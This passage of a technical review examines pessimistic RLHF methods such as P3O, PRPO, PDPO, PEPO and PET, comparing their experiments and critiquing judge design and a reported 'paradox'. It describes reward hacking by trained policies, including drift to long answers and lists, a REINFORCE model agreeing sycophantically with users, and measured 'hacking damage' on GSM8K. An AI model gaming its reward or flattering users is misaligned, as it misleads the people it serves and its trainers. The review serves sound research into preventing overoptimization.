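The two methods may average past policies differently. In Nash-EMA, Munos and colleagues average the policies' parameters, which only approximates a mixture of the policies themselves. For P3O, Gupta and colleagues write an average of the policies, but an implementation would presumably average parameters too, since storing thousands of past language models is impractical. Apart from this possible difference, P3O works like Nash-EMA when its preference model cannot be adjusted to disfavor the policy.

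The convergence proof in the Munos paper doesn't apply to either method. It covers Nash-MD, whose opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and π_ref. It also assumes that the preference model is fixed and that the policy can set each response's probability separately.

### PRPO

PRPO replaces the general preference model p(y, y') with the BTL probability under a reward model r. The rest of the loop stays the same, with r starting from the best-fitting reward model r_mle. Since each response has a single score, lowering that score reduces its win rate against every other response.

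The BTL assumption alone does not solve the hedging problem in the three-response example. An unrestricted opponent can still answer y3, and a reward model can still score y3 far above y1 or far below it without contradicting the data. The calculation from the previous section still applies, and the policy again splits evenly between y1 and y3, so PRPO needs a sensible opponent as much as P3O does.

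The objective also gains less from extreme scores than ordinary reward maximization does. Raising the gap between two rewards from 5 to 10 doubles the advantage in raw reward but lifts the win probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995. Gupta and colleagues note that one could replace the win probability with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which turns the first term of the objective into the difference in average reward, E[r(y)] − E[r(y')]. The opponent then has no direct effect on the policy's gradient and matters only for training the reward model. This version is close to two earlier pessimistic methods that need no adversarial training.

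### Pessimism in closed form

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a game between a policy and a reward model:

max over π, min over r of η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r; D).

Here L(r; D) is the log loss on the human comparisons, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline π_base is a fixed policy that the data cover, such as the distribution of preferred responses. The objective must subtract the baseline's reward because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

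Gupta and colleagues describe this method as solving the inner minimization in closed form. More exactly, Liu and colleagues first swap the order of max and min, then solve the maximization over policies. For a given reward, the best policy π_r again reweights π_ref by exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

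The best policy's penalized reward is β·log Z. Subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels that term and leaves −β·E_base[log π_r(y)] plus a constant. The whole game then reduces to minimizing

DPO loss + η·β·E_base[−log π(y)].

The second term is the ordinary loss for imitating example answers, which here come from the baseline. The swap is valid under regularity conditions that hold, for example, when the set of reward functions is convex, but neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form a convex set.

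Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a was preferred to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of b is zero, so a policy that splits evenly between a and the unseen c has the same loss as one that always answers a. If the baseline is the preferred response, the imitation term favours the policy that always answers a.

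Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) introduced PDPO, an offline baseline in the P3O paper, in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They also prove a more general version of the same weakness. If no response appears in more than one comparison and the policy can set each probability freely, a policy minimizes the DPO loss when it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response some probability, however small. Such a policy could almost always produce responses that appear in none of the comparisons. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches these solutions, but not which solutions minimize the loss.

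PDPO adds a penalty KL(π_ref‖π) to the DPO loss, which makes it implicitly pessimistic over rewards that nearly minimize that loss. The usual KL penalty has the two policies in the opposite order. PDPO's penalty averages over responses from π_ref, so it becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to a response that π_ref often produces. Since KL(π_ref‖π) equals −E_ref[log π(y)] plus a constant, PDPO has the same form as the loss of Liu and colleagues, with π_ref as the baseline.

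Both methods need much less compute than P3O because they neither sample from the policy during training nor maintain an adversary. However, the algebra depends on recovering a reward from a policy, so it does not extend to general preferences. It also fixes the comparison policy in advance, while P3O's opponent changes with the policy.

### Ensembles of policies and distributions over rewards

Several of these methods depend on knowing π_data, which is difficult in practice. P3O needs the probabilities under π_data when α is positive, and the guarantee of Liu and colleagues needs a baseline that the data cover. But preference datasets often contain answers from several proprietary models whose probabilities nobody outside the companies can compute.

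*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement with a method called PEPO. PEPO divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using small add-on weights for one shared base model. It then corrects the policies' probabilities for differences in scale, takes the lowest probability for each response, and normalizes the results. For example, ignoring the correction, suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6. The minima are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the combined policy gives the middle response 60 percent of the time, although it was not the most likely response under either policy.

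PEPO can sample from this combination by proposing a response from one policy and accepting it with the right probability. In the example, this takes two proposals on average, and more when the policies disagree more. A faster version combines the policies token by token. In Barla and colleagues' tests with a Llama model, it beat the starting model 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent for DPO plus an imitation loss. With a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2 and 72.4 percent.

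The guarantee holds only for a finite list of prompts and responses under the BTL assumption, and it weakens as the list grows. PEPO also does not produce a single model that a developer could train further. Because all its policies share a base model, they may share errors, as the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues studied did.

Another approach replaces each reward score with a probability distribution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an adversary shift that distribution towards low rewards at a KL cost. The resulting reward for a response is

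−β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

This formula has the same form as the one for P3O's best opponent, but it averages over possible rewards for one response instead of over opposing responses. It gives roughly the mean reward when β is large and roughly the lowest possible reward when β is near zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). The second term penalizes disagreement, like the penalties that earlier ensemble methods tuned by hand.

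The normal approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, while the approximation, with the usual sample variance, gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The exact formula cannot go below the lowest reward in the distribution. Like other ensemble methods, it therefore gives no protection against errors that all ten models share. P3O's preference model can keep changing during training, so it can in principle learn to penalize a flaw that no model in a fixed ensemble penalizes.

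## What the experiments show

Gupta and colleagues tested pessimism in a game with three responses, where they solved the objective almost exactly. They also tested it by training language models with P3O and PRPO, which only approximate the objective.

### The three-response game

The game resembles the earlier three-response example, except that the third response can be rare in the data rather than absent. Gupta and colleagues defined a matrix of true preferences, sampled 500 pairs of responses, drew a winner for each pair and fitted p_mle to the results. They varied the third response's share of the samples from 0 to 20 percent. They then solved three objectives by grid search over policies, opponents and preference models: the ordinary Nash game under p_mle, the pessimistic game with an unrestricted opponent (α = 0), and the pessimistic game with the opponent pulled towards the data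 (α = 0.1). They repeated this for nine preference matrices and averaged over 10 random seeds. They scored each solution by its lowest true win rate against any response that the data covered.

The version with α = 0.1 did well throughout. It helped most when the data almost never contained the third response and the true Nash policy rarely used it. When the true Nash policy relied on the third response, the method without pessimism could do better, because a few samples were enough to show that the response was useful. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend α = 0.1 as a safe default, not as the best choice in every case.

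The design favours that conclusion in two ways. First, the uncertainty set is the smallest one around p_mle that contains the true preferences, and nobody can size it that way with real data. Second, the score leaves out matches against any response with less than a 5 percent share, which are the matches where an unrestricted policy would benefit from hedging.

None of the nine matrices contains a response that is simply bad. In the main example, the third response beats the first 72.5 percent of the time and loses to the second equally often. The Nash policy gives it only 10 percent probability because of the cycle in the preferences, not because people dislike it.

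### Training language models

The first language model task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already trained on human-written summaries, and the reward and preference models had 3 billion parameters. The second task was to write the next reply in a conversation from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. For this task, the policy, reward and preference models were all based on PaLM and had 8 billion parameters. These models were small even for March 2025, and far weaker than those in use at the end of 2026.

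Gupta and colleagues ran each experiment for 20,000 steps and saved the policy every 500. The judge, Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared each pair of responses in both orders so that a preference for the first or second position would cancel out. P3O and PRPO used β = 10⁻⁵, which leaves almost no KL penalty, while the baselines used whichever β gave them the best judged results.

The table shows how often each method's best checkpoint won. The last column comes from a second helpfulness evaluation, which used a prompt for answers that were helpful but "not overly verbose".

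| Method | Opponent | Summarization | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | DPO | 65% | 69% | 60% |
| P3O | REINFORCE | 63% | 54% | 60% |
| P3O | Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% | 59% |
| PRPO | DPO | 60% | 62% | 59% |
| PRPO | REINFORCE | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| PRPO | Nash-EMA | 58% | 24% | 58% |

On summarization, both pessimistic methods beat all three baselines. On helpfulness, Nash-EMA was clearly the best under the first prompt, and PRPO also lost to REINFORCE. P3O beat PRPO 53 percent of the time on summarization and 59 percent on helpfulness, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the general preference model. With the concise prompt, P3O's win rate fell to 51 percent.

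The pessimistic methods also held up better over long runs. At the final checkpoint, P3O's win rates on summarization were 72 percent against DPO, 65 percent against REINFORCE and 70 percent against Nash-EMA, all higher than at the best checkpoints. Much of this increase is probably because the baselines declined. DPO in particular got substantially worse with prolonged training, even at its best β.

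The clearest case of overoptimization was REINFORCE on summarization with the KL penalty weight β at 0.01 or 0.001. The reward model it was trained on kept rating its summaries above the reference policy's almost every time, while the judge's preference for them fell steadily. P3O and PRPO used a penalty at least a hundred times weaker and showed no such fall. This is the best evidence in the paper that an adversarial preference model can limit overoptimization in place of a KL penalty.

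PDPO, the offline pessimistic baseline, did worse than P3O on most tests. P3O's final checkpoint won 67 percent of comparisons with PDPO's on summarization and 76 percent on helpfulness. But with the concise prompt, P3O's best checkpoint won only 55 percent of comparisons with PDPO's, a narrower margin than against any other baseline. PDPO also needs far less compute, so there is little reason to choose P3O over it for short, helpful answers.

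### Length and lists

The policies also differed in style. On summarization, DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA drifted towards long summaries, while P3O and PRPO settled at the average length of the summaries people preferred. On helpfulness, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers 40 to 50 percent longer than those of P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of REINFORCE's answers were lists, as were more than half of Nash-EMA's. P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the share of lists in the human data.

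These differences may be understated, because the training runs capped responses at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Several of the published REINFORCE answers break off mid-sentence at about that length, and might have grown longer under a higher cap. A higher cap might also have changed some of the judge's verdicts, since an unfinished answer is at a disadvantage.

In one of the published examples, which Gupta and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, a user thanked the assistant for a link. The P3O model replied with a short "You're welcome", while the REINFORCE model started an essay on the Salton Sea. The REINFORCE model had also learned to agree with the user, so it began its answer to a question about healthy lunches with "You are correct."

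Short answers can also leave out useful details. In one Reddit post, a runner describes knee and pelvis pain when running again a year after having a baby. P3O's summary mentions the pain but not the baby, while Nash-EMA's longer summary includes both.

### How much depends on the judge

Whether the judge penalizes such omissions depends on its instructions, and the summarization prompt described the judge as a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". The most common hack on this task is to write longer summaries, so the prompt penalizes the baselines for the length that distinguishes them from P3O. Users may well want shorter summaries, but the 63 to 66 percent win rates reflect differences in both quality and length, and the experiments include no second summarization prompt to separate the two.

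In the helpfulness evaluation, adding a request for concise answers to the judge's prompt raised P3O's win rate against Nash-EMA from 33 to 59 percent and PRPO's from 24 to 58 percent, even though the policies hadn't changed. Nash-EMA's win rate against DPO fell from 80 to 51 percent. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that pessimism is robust when the training and evaluation preferences differ. A more cautious reading is that P3O writes shorter answers and ranks first or second depending on how much the judge values brevity.

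No human raters checked which reading is closer to what people want. Gupta and colleagues also used the judge's scores to choose the settings and the best checkpoints, so each method's reported result is partly fitted to this judge. Comparing final checkpoints removes the effect of choosing checkpoints this way, but not the effect of choosing settings. The confidence intervals cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not variation between training runs, which matters for a method that trains two models against each other.

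The baselines do not include an ensemble of reward models, although ensembles were the best-known alternative and Eisenstein and colleagues had already tested them on the same summarization task. The paper also does not plot how P3O's results change with λ, though it shows in detail how much the baselines depend on β. One supposed attraction of pessimism is that it avoids this delicate tuning, but Gupta and colleagues tried seven values of λ on summarization and report only the best, so P3O may need careful tuning of λ instead.

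### What the comparison with Nash-EMA isolates

Nash-EMA is the most informative baseline because it is essentially P3O with a frozen preference model. The two also use different values of β, but Nash-EMA used the value that worked best for it. P3O's 66 percent win rate on summarization is therefore fairly direct evidence that the adversarial preference model helps, at least under a judge that favors short summaries. Nash-EMA beat REINFORCE only 51 percent of the time on that task, so replacing the reward model with a preference model and an opponent made little difference without pessimism.

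The comparison between PRPO and REINFORCE is harder to interpret. PRPO adds an opponent, replaces raw reward with win probability, and lets the reward model change, and any of these could explain the result.

The language model runs also do not test the paper's main theoretical proposal, which is to keep the opponent close to the data. Only the small game tests it. All the reported language model runs used α = 0, which, as Gupta and colleagues note, makes the objective equivalent to the pessimistic game with an unrestricted opponent. Their own three-response example shows that this version is flawed.

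They set α = 0 because, they say, π_ref and π_data were similar in these experiments, so α would not affect P3O's behaviour. This is true of the exact objective but not of the algorithm they ran, because the moving average drifts away from π_ref during training and a positive α would pull the opponent back. It is also doubtful that the two policies were similar in the helpfulness experiments, where π_ref was a PaLM model but the human raters compared answers from Anthropic's models.

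The flaw did not ruin the results, probably because P3O's opponent is much more limited than the one in the theory. It only produces the kinds of responses that the policy has recently produced, so the policy never faces an unknown response chosen to beat it and has no incentive to hedge.

Gupta and colleagues contradict themselves on how far the policies moved from π_ref. In the main text, they write that REINFORCE stayed closer to π_ref than P3O and PRPO did on summarization, and infer that the pessimistic policies changed a lot, but in better ways than by changing length. In a figure caption, they write that the pessimistic methods consistently had the lower KL divergence. If the main text is right, P3O found good summaries that a strong KL penalty would have ruled out. If the caption is right, some of P3O's advantage may come from staying close to π_ref, which a KL penalty would also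 have made it do.

### PET: pessimism without a KL penalty

Stronger evidence on this point comes from PET, the method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, which drops the KL penalty. PET starts from an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses from the starting policy, picks the one with the highest reward, and lowers that reward relative to the reward of a reference response. A second term keeps the model's predictions in line with the human comparisons. The response that PET picks changes as the rewards change. PPO then trains a policy on the finished reward model in the usual way, which avoids P3O's difficulty of training a policy and an adversary at the same time.

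The main test used TL;DR again, with 1-billion-parameter models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters judged the summaries against human-written ones, with these win rates:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training collapsed on the ordinary reward but not on the pessimistic one. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward ended up at a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary reward with a penalty. PET had trained the reward model only against the best of 64 responses, and picking those produces a KL divergence of at most about 3.2. The reward model apparently stayed pessimistic about responses much further from the reference policy than those it was trained on.

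The best pessimistic result scored only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary reward with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. Using both was worse than using either alone. In direct comparisons with six baselines, PET's win rates ranged from 50.1 to 72.0 percent.

The gain was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. In this task, the model that labelled the training comparisons also scored the results, so the score was the true objective. PET reached 98.3 percent, while the best baseline, DPO, reached 95.0 percent. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that PET also removed most of the reward model's bias towards long responses. This agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found for P3O and PRPO.

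### Caution: pessimism when choosing among answers

Mathematics problems don't need a judge, because a program can check the answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used such problems to test pessimism in best-of-n sampling, without training a policy. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the language model. The network's predictions tend to be poor on unusual responses, and the method subtracts the prediction error, multiplied by a weight, from the reward.

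The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy with the plain reward model peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512.

Most of that gain does not need the reward model. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward gave 80.3 percent at 512. Ignoring the reward was also the best option on two harder benchmarks. On MATH-500 it scored 11.9 percent, against 10.1 for the combination and 8.5 for the reward model alone. On BigBench-Hard the scores were 22.1, 11.0 and 1.7 percent. So the penalty often helped by counteracting a reward model that made the choice of answers worse on these tasks.

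Part of the effect also comes from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer after a special marker, and typical responses included it. Yu and colleagues explain that the penalty filters out responses without the marker, including some with the right answer. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether pessimism can stop best-of-n from getting worse as n grows, but a weak test of whether pessimism finds better reasoning.

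Their uncertainty estimate also differs from P3O's. It measures how unusual a response is for the language model, not how little we can learn about it from the human comparisons. A response can be typical of the model even if nobody has compared responses like it.

### A reported paradox

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to count against pessimism. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, using β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three reward models as the reward. They measured hacking damage by adding up how far this reward exceeded true accuracy, after dividing each by its starting value. The damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, so the most conservative starting model, the one with the highest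 β, had the most damage.

This experiment varies the strength of the KL constraint, which P3O nearly removes. If the result holds, it is a reason for caution about conservative DPO training, but not about pessimism based on uncertainty.

There are also reasons to doubt the result. The KL penalty in the second stage also grows with β, so the three runs differed in both stages, and the experiment cannot show that the first stage caused the damage. With only three runs, this order would also come up by chance one time in six.

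A more serious problem is that the damage measure counts only positive gaps between learned reward and accuracy, and the gap was negative for most of the training. In the run with the lowest β, it reached about −3 million, probably because the first batch contained no correct answers and the formula therefore divided later accuracy by a constant of about 10⁻⁷. A single correct answer in a later batch would then make the gap hugely negative and the counted damage zero, which alone could make the least conservative run look the safest.

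The proposed mechanism does not fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β narrows the range of responses and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to that training data. The paper's proof also ends with entropy rising with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to establish. The reward models disagreed slightly more at higher β (an average spread of 2.09 against 1.80), but that is a small difference to explain a nearly fivefold increase in damage.
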